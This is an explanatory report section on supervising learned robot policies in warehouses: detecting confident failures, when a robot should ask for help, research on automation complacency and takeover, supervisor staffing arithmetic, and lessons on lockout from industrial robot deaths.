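Methods that look for hesitation, disagreement or unfamiliar internal values can all miss a policy that does the wrong thing smoothly in a scene much like its training data. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, and they warn against relying on it alone for safety around people. A parcel arm faces the same kind of problem with the clear bag over a cardboard box.

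To catch such errors, engineers need evidence other than the policy's confidence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that sends video of the robot to a vision-language model during the task. The prompt describes the task, gives the elapsed time and the time limit, and instructs the model to describe how the robot and the relevant objects are moving before judging whether the robot is failing. Such a monitor could detect that an arm has stopped with the job half done, even when the policy's confidence is high.

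But a vision-language model can be overconfident too, as the experiments with the cup and the bins showed, and it may have as much trouble detecting clear film as the arm's own software does. A different kind of sensor may help more. If a scale in the gripper registers twice the weight listed for the parcel, the arm has probably lifted two. The scale can catch the error only after the lift, as can the cameras Plus One uses to look for doubles where parcels land. Both can keep an error the robot was confident about from reaching the sorter, but neither can make the robot ask for help before it picks.

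### When asking is worth the cost

Asking whenever *p*, the robot's chance of success alone, is below 1 − *a*/*c*, where *a* is the cost of asking and *c* the cost of a failure, is the right rule only if help always succeeds. If help succeeds with probability *h*, the robot should ask when the expected loss from acting is greater than the cost of asking plus the expected loss after help:

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *a* + (1 − *h*) × *c*

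This is the same as asking whether *h* − *p*, the amount by which help improves the chance of success, is greater than *a*/*c*, the cost of a request divided by the cost of a failure. If a request costs $2.50, help must add more than five percentage points when a failure costs $50, and more than 50 when a failure costs $5.

Conformal prediction doesn't take these costs into account. In the earlier example, the options scored 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the robot acted. Suppose the top option really has an 85% chance of success and a person would be right 98% of the time. Help would raise the chance of success by 13 percentage points, so the robot should ask if a failure costs $50 and act if it costs $5. Engineers can choose a stricter target where failures are expensive, but a single target applies the same standard to crushing a box of medicine and dropping a box of socks. The cost rule, however,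 needs a score that is close to the true chance of success. Engineers can check this by counting how many past picks with scores around 0.85 succeeded.

The rule also explains why a low chance of success does not by itself justify calling a remote supervisor. If a suction cup is torn, the arm may succeed 30% of the time alone and 32% of the time after a crew chief clicks on the parcel. If a failure costs $50, those two percentage points are worth $1, less than the $2.50 cost of the call. Sending a local worker to replace the cup might cost $50, but if that restores the success rate to 98%, it saves an average of $34 per pick and pays for itself by the second pick. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the decision to step in on a software agent should depend on whether doing so now would change the outcome, not just on how likely the agent is to fail.

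A company can estimate *h* from its logs by comparing results after help for each type of problem. Asking is also more disruptive when the supervisor is already dealing with another robot.

### False alarms and silent misses

Even a good detector produces many needless requests if few cases are ambiguous. Suppose an arm makes 1,000 picks an hour and 2% of them are ambiguous. A detector that catches 90% of these makes 18 needed requests and misses two. If it also raises a false alarm on 3% of the 980 ordinary picks, it makes about 29 needless requests. The supervisor then receives about 47 requests an hour, of which 38% are needed.

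An engineer could raise the alarm threshold. Suppose this reduces false alarms to 1% of ordinary picks but also lowers detection of ambiguous cases to 80%. The supervisor now gets 16 needed requests and about ten needless ones, while four ambiguous cases go through without a request. Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of a miss. If each request costs $2.50 and every miss leads to a $50 failure, the total cost rises from about $219 to $265 an hour. If a failure costs $5, the total falls from about $129 to $85.

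The supervisor can see needless requests but not the times when the robot needs help and doesn't ask. Suppose new packaging halves the detection rate to 45%, roughly the proportional drop that Karli and colleagues found in changed scenes, and false alarms stay the same. The arm now makes nine needed requests an hour and fails to make 11 others. The supervisor sees total requests fall from about 47 to 38 an hour, while missed requests rise more than fivefold.

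A random check of the picks that the arm made without asking will reveal the change only if the sample is large. About one such pick in 480 was a missed ambiguous case before the new packaging, and about one in 87 is now. In a sample of 500, an inspector would expect to find one missed case before the change and about six after it. A sample of 50 would probably contain none, either before or after.

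## Whether a supervisor can answer in time and judge well

A robot's request for help is useful only if the supervisor can answer before the scene changes and is right more often than the robot would have been alone. Psychologists studied this problem long before parcel robots existed, mostly in process plants, aircraft and simulators. Little of their work covers fenced industrial arms, so its relevance depends on how closely the supervisor's job resembles the jobs they studied.

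### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they know how to specify and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tend to be difficult, and they often arise when something has already gone wrong. The operator also no longer does the easier work that kept their skills in practice.

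Bainbridge pointed out that an expert operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily remember what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

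Operators also need to know what is happening now. Bainbridge described manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time for this. A crew chief who sees one image of a clear bag over a box is in a similar position. Six seconds may be plenty if the image contains everything that matters, but the image won't show that the arm has just dropped four similar bags.

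Having someone watch all the time doesn't solve the problem. Laboratory studies cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that the plant had installed because it made better decisions than they did.

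Bainbridge's argument fits supervised robots better when they rarely ask for help. Twenty parcel arms that each make 1,500 picks an hour, and need help with 1.5% of them, send 450 requests an hour. Their supervisor gets plenty of practice at telling parcels apart, but not at dealing with a torn suction cup or a smoking battery. If engineers cut the rate to 0.01%, the same arms send three requests an hour, and these will probably be unusual. The supervisor is then much more like the operator Bainbridge described. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. A company that treats supervisors as temporary teachers may therefore have to spend more on training each one as its robots improve.

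*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software agents. Developers who mostly review code written by an agent can become so detached from it that they have trouble finding and fixing even simple mistakes. Some of this evidence comes from developers' own accounts, which show that developers currently complain of this problem but don't measure how much skill they have lost.

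### Taking over after passive monitoring

Endsley and Kiris tested part of Bainbridge's argument in a 1995 experiment. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that advises or decides using stored rules, and the researchers then made the system fail. People with less situation awareness, or a poorer grasp of what was going on around them, took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control they had kept while the system worked made a major difference. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with whether people receive the information they need, which is separate from whether they can control the machine.

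One experiment can't establish a general pattern. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, a broader finding from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results while the automation works but leaves people worse off when it fails, just as taller trees fall further. The degree is higher when a machine does more of the work or takes over later stages of it, such as choosing an action.

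The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by how automated they were and compared this order with the order of the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, −1 means they are exactly opposite, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when people had to resume the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness, although only five of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found a loss. The Endsley and Kiris experiment found much stronger negative correlations, about −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure.

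The drop in performance after a failure was largest when the automation had moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between automation and later manual performance was −0.90, but only two of them appear to have tested people's ability to resume the task. This evidence supports giving people some part in choosing actions, but it is too weak to determine exactly how much.

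In the experiment most relevant to industrial robots, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal situations. As automation increased, routine performance improved, while workload and awareness fell. All three correlations were perfect, which shows that each measure moved consistently in one direction, but not how large the changes were.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a dynamic control task at different levels of automation. They recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been physically carrying out the task themselves. The same could happen in warehouses that expect a remote supervisor to switch from clicking on parcels to teleoperation in an emergency, because someone who is good at choosing parcels may be badly out of practice at steering a gripper.

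Research on cars suggests that awareness affects some parts of a takeover more than others. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better awareness were quicker to look in the right place and operate the driving-mode switch. Awareness explained little about slower, more deliberate responses once the analysis accounted for another factor. A quick first click is therefore poor evidence that a supervisor has understood the situation.

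Jamieson and Skraaning question whether experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, because complex systems may behave in ways that cannot be predicted from simpler ones. Wickens and colleagues reply that the critics' own study, which found no effect, did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Both could be partly right about a warehouse, where choosing between two parcels on a screen is close to a laboratory task but diagnosing a fault that involves the belt, the network and a new gripper is not. A plant should therefore use the experiments to decide what to test, and then measure how its own supervisors perform.

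### When the robot shows its preferred answer

A crew chief can also accept the software's suggestions too readily. If the screen highlights a suggested parcel, accepting it with one click is easier than checking it. Because most suggestions are right, the crew chief rarely notices any trouble from accepting them without a careful look. Such over-reliance can lead people to follow bad suggestions and miss problems the software has not flagged.

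Even occasional inattention has a large effect, because the robot refers the cases in which its judgment is weakest. Suppose its first choice is right in 70% of these cases, and a crew chief who looks carefully is right in 95%. If the crew chief accepts the first choice without looking in four cases out of ten, overall accuracy falls to 85%, and the error rate triples from 5% to 15%. In 12% of the referred cases, the crew chief has approved the robot's mistake without looking. If the robots learn from these answers, the next policy is trained on those mistakes as if they were human decisions.

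Checking every suggestion also adds work. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too. She also argued that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice at thinking through the problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people did worse when they and the computer produced the options jointly than when either did it alone.

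Supervisors who answer faster may not answer better. In *Embodied Supervision* (2024), people supervised an automated controller and chose its targets. When a joystick in front of them moved to show the controller's command, they chose sooner but performed worse. Some participants ignored the joystick and others found it distracting, so blind agreement was probably not the only reason they did worse. People who felt the command through the joystick did better, perhaps because they had learned in training what the movements meant.

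A NASA presentation argues that transparency, which helps people stay aware of what automation is doing, can improve how they respond to failures without giving up the benefits of automation. For the clear bag and the box, a transparent screen might show that the two best options have nearly equal scores, or that a scale under the belt has registered more weight than the label lists. The crew chief would still have to judge which option to click. Alternatively, the software could hide its recommendation until the crew chief has chosen, and ask for a second look only if the two disagree. This takes longer, so it is most useful where a wrong pick is expensive.

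### How many robots one person can serve

If a robot runs for ten minutes between requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, it needs 30 seconds of attention in every ten and a half minutes. The most robots one supervisor could serve is therefore:

(running time + answer time) / answer time = (600 + 30) / 30 = 21

To reach 21, the requests would have to arrive one after another without overlapping, and the supervisor could never rest. Real requests bunch together, so robots have to wait. A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that answer times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones. If *S* is the average answer time and ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy, the average wait before the supervisor turns to a request is:

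*S* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With ten robots, one request arrives per minute on average, so ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 30 seconds. With 15 robots, ρ is 0.75 and the wait is 90 seconds. With 20, two requests arrive per minute, which is the most the supervisor can answer. When requests bunch together, they create a backlog that the supervisor can't reliably clear, so the average wait keeps growing.

The model exaggerates the problem by assuming that stopped robots keep making requests at the same rate. A robot that is already waiting does not need to send another request. The last column of the table allows for this.

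| Robots | Average wait, simple model | Average wait if stopped robots send no new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 15 | 90 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 20 | Queue never settles | 83 seconds |

Even in the more forgiving version, each of the 20 robots is stopped about 16% of the time, compared with 5% if it had its own supervisor. Some waits are also much longer than the average. In the simple model, about 18% of requests wait more than a minute with ten robots, and about 45% with 15. If an arm sends a parcel to the reject bin after a minute without an answer, a supervisor with 15 arms may never get to judge a large share of the hard cases.

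Both versions assume that all requests are equally urgent, that the supervisor answers them in order and never tires, and that each robot needs help independently of the others. The last assumption is doubtful in a warehouse. If a supplier starts using metallic film, every arm on the line may ask for help within minutes. A fleet that normally needs half of one person's time could then need several people at once.

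The same arithmetic gives very different limits for different fleets. A parcel arm that makes a pick every 2.4 seconds and needs help with 1.5% of its picks runs for about 160 seconds between requests. If each answer takes six seconds, one person could serve at most 27 such arms. In the new installation that Suay and colleagues studied, an arm working at the same pace would have run for less than four seconds between requests, so one person could have served only one arm. A company should therefore recalculate its staffing whenever a new model, threshold or product changes the request rate, and should count needless requests in full.

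### A robot that learns when help is useful

Dropping requests where help would achieve little can reduce the load. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to do this for a robot that explores unfamiliar places. The software learned to use the robot's recent movements and a map of its immediate surroundings to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. These predictions serve much the same purpose as *p* and *h* in the cost rule for asking. The software then learned from recorded missions when a request was likely to be worthwhile, including its effects on later progress.

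The training data came from 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like surroundings, in which people could help by placing a waypoint for the robot. The software received a reward when the robot explored new ground or help led to progress. It received a penalty when help achieved nothing, or when nobody answered a request and the robot made progress anyway.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the software outdoors with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised three ten-minute missions in random order. In one mission the robot never alerted the supervisor. In another, a fixed rule triggered an alert if the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored no new ground for ten seconds. In the third, the learned software decided when to ask for help. Only that decision was learned, and conventional planning software steered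 the robot. The supervisors watched a map and placed waypoints when they thought the robot needed one. They also had to check images of objects the robot had detected, which competed for their attention.

| Average result per mission | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
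| Time from alert to recovery | Not applicable | 14.0 seconds | 11.0 seconds |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned rule, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rule and sent 37% fewer alerts. The differences in recovery time, in how much people trusted the robot, and in how useful they found the alerts were small enough to be due to chance. Several people said the alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects. Even with the learned rule, more than a third of the alerts did not lead to useful help.

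The researchers compared novices and experts only in simulation, using simulated supervisors based on the behaviour of 27 people in an earlier study. They ran 100 missions, half with novice-like help and half with expert-like help. With the fixed rule, the robot took an average of 101 seconds to recover with a novice's help and 71 seconds with an expert's. With the learned rule, it took 41 and 29 seconds. The robot also explored more ground with a novice and the learned rule (217 m²) than with an expert and the fixed rule (199 m²). In this simulation, choosing the right moment to ask improved results more than having an expert answer. But the simulated supervisors answered immediately, so the comparison leaves out response time, one of the main ways real people might differ.

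Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations from the simulation, each with and without human help, a method that a factory could copy. With help, the robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more. This comparison measures the benefit of help directly, whereas a log records only the progress the robot made after someone helped, which it might have made anyway.

The outdoor study is encouraging, but a warehouse can learn little from it about a full shift. Ten minutes is well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit, each person had only one robot, and the researchers leave to future work the case where several robots compete for one person's attention. The learned rule could also cause problems over months. If the robot stops asking for help in situations where a novice's past help was poor, the novice gets no practice in them, and the software collects no evidence that the novice has improved.

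### When the worker objects and the robot has not asked

A worker may also think a robot is making a mistake when it has not asked for help. For example, a worker near the belt might see an arm picking up leaking parcels or sending one customer's boxes down the wrong chute. The robot's software has not detected a problem, so only the worker can raise it.

People are often reluctant to take over from a machine. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes pilot experiments in which remote operators listened to a machine talking with a person. The operators could take over whenever they thought the person had lost interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the arrangement no better than the fully automatic system. The researchers suspected that the operators had not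 had enough time to get used to the system, or felt it was rude to interrupt. They then added a message that appeared when the software detected that someone needed to take over.

A factory worker may not feel rude about interrupting an arm, but may still hesitate because the arm has probably been right thousands of times, the worker can't see what information the software is using, and a stop holds up colleagues. Prompts don't help with mistakes the software hasn't detected. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study mainly relied on visible signs of trouble, such as the robot slowing down, standing still or returning to places it had already explored. A robot that smoothly does the wrong thing shows none of these signs.

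The cost rule for robots also applies to the worker's doubts. If a pause costs $2.50 and would prevent a $50 failure, the worker should pause the arm whenever a doubt has more than a 5% chance of being right. A worker who follows this rule might be wrong most of the time and still save the company money. A manager who counts only the mistaken stops will conclude that they lose money, and may discourage workers who are judging the risk well. The case for stopping is stronger if the failure could injure someone.

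The worker therefore needs a way to pause the arm without first proving that it is wrong. A normal stop button near the belt is enough. Pressing it should send an image and the worker's reason, even if it is only "leaking", to someone who can examine the robot's recent picks and settings. Until that person answers, the arm should not restart just because its software reports high confidence. The worker should also hear what the person found. Otherwise the worker can't learn which doubts were justified, and may stop raising them.

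### Conditions for meaningful oversight

Human oversight is meaningful only if the supervisor can improve the result. The experiments and the arithmetic suggest the conditions for this, and a plant can test each one regardless of what the law requires.

The supervisor first needs enough time to look and decide before the robot takes its default action. To test this, a plant could replay recorded cases to its supervisors, allowing six seconds for some and a minute for others. If accuracy is clearly higher with a minute, six seconds is too short for that kind of case. The plant should also record how many requests expire unanswered in its busiest hour, because a daily average will understate how often this happens at peak times.

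The supervisor's workload must also be manageable. Engineers can compare each supervisor's error rate with the number of requests in the previous ten minutes, then run a drill in which ten robots ask for help at once. They should examine quiet periods in the same way, because a supervisor who has waited an hour for a request may be rested but no longer know clearly what the robots are doing. A workload questionnaire such as the one Jiang and colleagues used can reveal strain before errors increase.

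The supervisor's screen must also show the facts that matter to the decision, including recent changes to the robot. A plant can test this by having an inspector handle a sample of real parcels while supervisors judge the same parcels on their screens. If they agree about cardboard boxes but not about clear film, the screen is missing something the inspector can see or feel. Every screen should also have a "can't tell" option so that guesses aren't logged as decisions.

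Competence is harder to judge from ordinary work, since easy cases can hide a loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. A plant could also mix recorded cases with known answers into the queue, without sending the supervisor's responses to a real arm. The robot's highlighted option should be wrong in some of these cases. If a supervisor rejects all of 60 wrong suggestions, the plant can be about 95% confident that the supervisor's true miss rate on similar cases is below 5%. Some cases should be of a kind the supervisor has never seen. Bainbridge wrote that nobody can be taught about unknown faults, so training has to develop general strategies for them.

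A competent supervisor with a clear view also needs the authority to refuse every option and stop the robot. *Humanwashing* distinguishes between information and control, and someone who can see a problem on a screen but has to ask a manager before stopping the arm has only the information. A plant can test this authority with a drill in which a supervisor or a worker beside the belt stops an arm during normal production without warning the shift manager, and an observer records whether it stays stopped and who restarts it. If supervisors have never rejected all the options offered in thousands of logged requests, they may not know that they can, or may not dare to.

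Supervisors also need to learn how their answers turned out, because practice teaches little without feedback. A crew chief who clicks on a bag and immediately gets another image may never learn that the bag was torn, and a parcel sent to the wrong city may not turn up for days. A plant can ask supervisors to estimate how often their answers fail for clear film, damaged boxes and other common problems, then compare the estimates with the logged results. Large errors mean the feedback is missing, late or too vague to learn from.

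The last condition is that a plant must not penalize people for stopping a robot. At 1,500 picks an hour, an arm loses 125 picks in a five-minute stop. If supervisors' pay or ratings depend on pick rates, those lost picks count against them, while the benefit of catching a mistake may appear only in another department's figures. A plant can check whether people who stop robots more often receive lower bonuses, worse shifts or more critical reviews. It can also ask workers anonymously about times they wanted to stop a robot and didn't, and compare their answers with the log of stops. If many workers describe such times and the log contains hardly any stops, the stop button may provide little oversight even if it works perfectly.

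## What accidents show about hidden robot states and unannounced changes

A worker who enters a cell wrongly believing that the robot can't move can be killed, whereas a remote supervisor who misjudges a parcel usually causes only a sorting error. Investigators' reports, court papers and press coverage describe several such deaths, most of them involving conventional robots. In many cases, someone lacked a fact that another person knew or could have found out. But cutting the power and locking it off would have protected most of the victims regardless of what they knew.

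### What the injury counts include

The most detailed US count of robot-related deaths is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Layne searched official descriptions of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power.

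In at least 24 of the 41 deaths (59%), somebody was maintaining the robot at the time. Seventeen descriptions specified the work, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Local workers still have to do much of this work when a remote supervisor can't fix a fault from a screen. The share of descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Layne points out that the descriptions also became more detailed, so maintenance may have been just as common in the earlier deaths.

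The 59% doesn't measure how dangerous maintenance is, because nobody recorded how long people spent on it. Maintenance was about 27 times as deadly per hour as everything else people did near robots if it took up 5% of their time there, and about six times as deadly if it took up 20%.

NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). That is 20 more than Layne found, over a period two years shorter. Layne excluded cases where the description mentioned a robot only as part of the person's usual job, which may explain some of the difference, and he thinks his own figure is too low. Robot injuries have no standard classification, as NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes, so investigators depend on keywords. For example, Michigan's workplace safety agency describes the machine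 that killed Ronald Adams in 2025 as "a motorized arm", which none of Layne's search terms would have found.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents that caused severe injuries from 2015 to 2022, using employers' reports to the federal safety agency, OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers or fracturing bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. Employers must send OSHA these reports only when a worker loses an eye, has an amputation or is hospitalized, so the reports leave out lesser injuries and near misses. They also cover only employers under federal OSHA, whereas Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count, has its own agency.

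Layne's categories don't include what the victim knew about the robot's state, and the 2024 study calls for more structured and detailed descriptions. So evidence on hidden states has to come from individual cases.

### Robots that were still but not switched off

The first known robot death in the United States happened in 1979. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* recounts that the inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan had a problem, so Robert Williams went to fetch parts by hand. As he climbed into the storage rack, the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The machine kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found him. Williams needed to know that the vehicles were still running, and whoever sent him could have checked. The plant had a tagging system for such work, but according to Hackaday nobody had taught him to use it.

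Lockout would have protected him even without that knowledge. In lockout, a worker disconnects a machine from its energy supply and locks the switch or valve so that nobody can turn the machine back on. A US federal rule, quoted by the Michigan Court of Appeals, requires employers to control energy in this way, or with warning tags, when an unexpected start could injure someone doing maintenance. The rule also covers stored energy, such as the energy in a raised robot arm that could drop when it loses power.

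Kenji Urada died in Japan in 1981 after climbing over a safety fence to repair a robot. The fence had an interlock that cut the robot's power when somebody opened the fence, but climbing over didn't trigger it. Hackaday reports that Urada then accidentally started the robot, which was in manual mode, and that his colleagues did not know they could stop it by opening the fence. Lockout would have prevented the movement. Better information might have helped his colleagues stop the robot, though perhaps not in time.

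More recent cases show that a worker can easily mistake a waiting robot for one that is off. In a death described by Michigan State University, a technician entered a welding cell on a line that often stopped. The transfer robot activated while he was kneeling in front of a rack of parts. Co-workers said the robot had trouble when its sensors did not detect a part on the rack, so it may have been waiting for that signal. The technician had not put his own lock on the gate's interlock key. Doing so would probably have kept the robot from restarting while he was inside.

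In another case from Michigan State University, a worker went into a cell to clean sensors. The cell had a two-key system in which removing one key from the control panel put the robot in manual mode, and the worker then needed that key to release the gate. A fault let the gate open with the key still in the panel, so anyone who saw an open gate could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the robot was in manual mode. Even a working system would have left the power on. The worker had entered at a point with no barrier, so repairing the gate alone would not have saved him, but lockout would have.

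Layne describes a similar death involving a laser-guided forklift, which restarted while a worker was trying to remove debris from it. All these robots were motionless but powered, much like an arm waiting for a crew chief's answer.

### A robot from the next zone

Workers may need to know the state of more robots than the nearest one. Wanda Holbrook died in July 2015 at a trailer hitch factory in Ionia, Michigan. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021) describes a line of six enclosed zones separated by retractable walls. During production, the walls lowered partway so that a robot could place parts in the next zone. Her husband's lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, alleges that a robot from section 130 entered the section where she was working and crushed her head between two hitch assemblies.

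The robot in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* may have worked as programmed, since the court described placing assemblies in the next zone as its ordinary task. Law360's summaries of the lawsuit nonetheless call it faulty. Holbrook needed to know that the robot still had power and could reach her. The engineers who designed the line knew about its reach, and the control system must have registered whether the robot was running.

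A diagram at the door showing which robots could enter each zone would have given her the first fact but not the second. State inspectors concluded that a lockout device could have halted the machine, and regulators proposed a $7,000 fine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. A lockout device or a door interlock would have protected her only if it also stopped the neighbouring robot.

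### The restart at Goseong

On 21 September 2026, a robot crushed a man in his forties at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, owned by an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. He died four days later. Press accounts agree that the robot had stopped because of a problem and that somebody restarted it while he was still inside, but they differ on how this happened.

Seoul Shinmun reports the police's provisional account. The robot, which detected products and pressed them into packaging, stopped at about 11:45, and the man and a colleague went underneath to check it. The colleague came out first and restarted the machine, thinking the other man had also left. The iNews24 report *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) puts the accident at 11:59, during a test of loading export goods onto pallets. In this version, workers fixed the problem and were told to leave, but nobody noticed that the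 man, a contractor's employee, was still arranging products on a pallet. The two reports also differ on whether the labour ministry ordered work to stop on the day of the accident or the day he died.

In both versions, the person who restarted the robot did not know that the man was inside the cell. The man also needed to know that a restart was coming. A record of the robot's software, limits and modes would have contained neither fact. A simple gate interlock might not have helped either, because someone can be inside when the gate is closed. If the man had put his own lock on the power switch and kept the key, his colleague could not have restarted the robot by mistake. A sensor covering the whole floor of the cell could also have blocked the restart, if it could detect a man leaning over a pallet.

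Supervising remotely could make this mistake more likely, because the supervisor sees only what the cameras show. That is another reason to leave the reset to someone on site, who can first check that the cell is empty.

### The death of Ronald Adams

Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, died on 7 April 2025 at Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. MIOSHA, the state's safety agency, reports in *2025 Fatality Information* (2025) that he was doing maintenance near a conveyor line when a motorized arm pinned him to the conveyor. The agency based this entry on the first report of the accident, not on its investigation. In July 2026, a MIOSHA spokesperson said the case "remains open", according to World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026).

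Many of the other public details come from a lawsuit by his widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams. *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, in the Serbian newspaper Večernje novosti, relays the Detroit News's account of the court papers. Adams was working on a large machine that washed engine parts, and his two colleagues had gone on a break. The lawsuit alleges that somebody had used a special key to bypass the washer's safety mechanism electronically, and that this allowed Adams to work on the washer while the robotic arm that loaded it was not in a safe mode. His lawyer told the Detroit News that there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. The court papers also indicate that a worker had reported two days earlier that the robot system had moved while in a test mode.

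Fives Cinetic, which the lawsuit names as the washer's supplier, replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. The judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the lawsuit, so the case can continue, but the ruling does not establish that the allegations are true. World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet that campaigns on the case, reported that the plant had almost no working lockout system and that managers admitted distributing bypass keys widely. By July 2026, MIOSHA had published no findings confirming or refuting this.

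If the allegations are correct, Adams needed to know that the bypass was active and that the arm could still move. Whoever used the key knew about the bypass, and at least one worker knew about the movement in test mode. It is unclear whether Adams knew about either. A record posted at the washer could have given him both facts and a reason to stay out until somebody had isolated the arm. A record had a better chance of preventing the death in this case than in any of the others.

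Still, a record would have helped only if whoever used the key had written it down and Adams had read it. An interlock doesn't protect anyone while it is bypassed. Cutting the arm's power and locking it off would have kept the motors from moving the arm, even with the bypass active. Locking out only the washer might not have been enough.

### A worker who knew the robots were running

Sometimes the victim knows that the robot has power. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary of a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old employee had adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them so that he could check the repair. The employee watched two complete cycles. During the third, he entered the area around one of the robots, which came down on his head.

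He had requested the restart himself, so he knew better than almost anyone what the robots were doing, and a configuration record would probably not have helped him. He couldn't have used lockout during the test, since the robots needed power to run. An interlock that stopped the robot when he entered its area would have protected him, as would a place to watch the sensor from outside. If the check required someone to stand close, the robot should have been in manual mode.

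### Why lockout also depends on information

These cases support the view that designers should put physical protection ahead of warnings. A record written at 8:00 can't show that a colleague is about to restart the robot at 11:45, but a personal lock prevents the restart even if the colleague hasn't read anything.

But lockout protects people only if they use it, and frequent stoppages make that less likely. Suppose a line stops ten times a shift, each jam takes one minute to clear, and locking off the power and restoring it takes five. Full lockout every time would increase downtime from ten minutes to an hour per shift. Designers can reduce the temptation to skip lockout by putting the lock beside the gate and making the restart quick, or by preventing the jams. Remote recovery such as Symbotic's may also improve safety by reducing how often people go inside, though workers would then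 get less practice at entering safely.

A worker also needs information to lock out the right equipment. Holbrook's case shows that the danger may come from a robot in the next zone, and in Adams's case the washer and the arm that loaded it were separate machines. Someone who locks the obvious switch but leaves another source of movement connected may feel safer without being any safer. The worker needs an accurate list of everything that can move into the area and where to disconnect it. After disconnecting the equipment, the worker should try to start it to check that it stays still.

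### What carries over to learned policies

Most of these lessons apply to an arm bolted to the floor, whatever program it runs. Disconnecting a motor prevents it from carrying out a learned movement just as it would a programmed one. A learned policy also doesn't change the risk that a colleague will restart the arm too early or that someone will bypass a gate. The lessons apply less easily to robots that move around a warehouse, which have no cell to lock, and to humanoids, which may fall when they lose power.

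People can predict a robot's movements less reliably from experience when a learned policy controls it. A conventional robot usually repeats its path, so people can learn where it goes, though they can still be wrong. Hackaday describes a worker who died in 1984 when the back end of a robot crushed him in a spot he had apparently thought was safe. If a learned policy makes a dangerous movement in 1% of cycles, a worker who watches two cycles has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have to watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing the movement at least once. After an update, those 300 cycles may no longer be relevant, and a worker who doesn't know about the update has no reason to start watching again.

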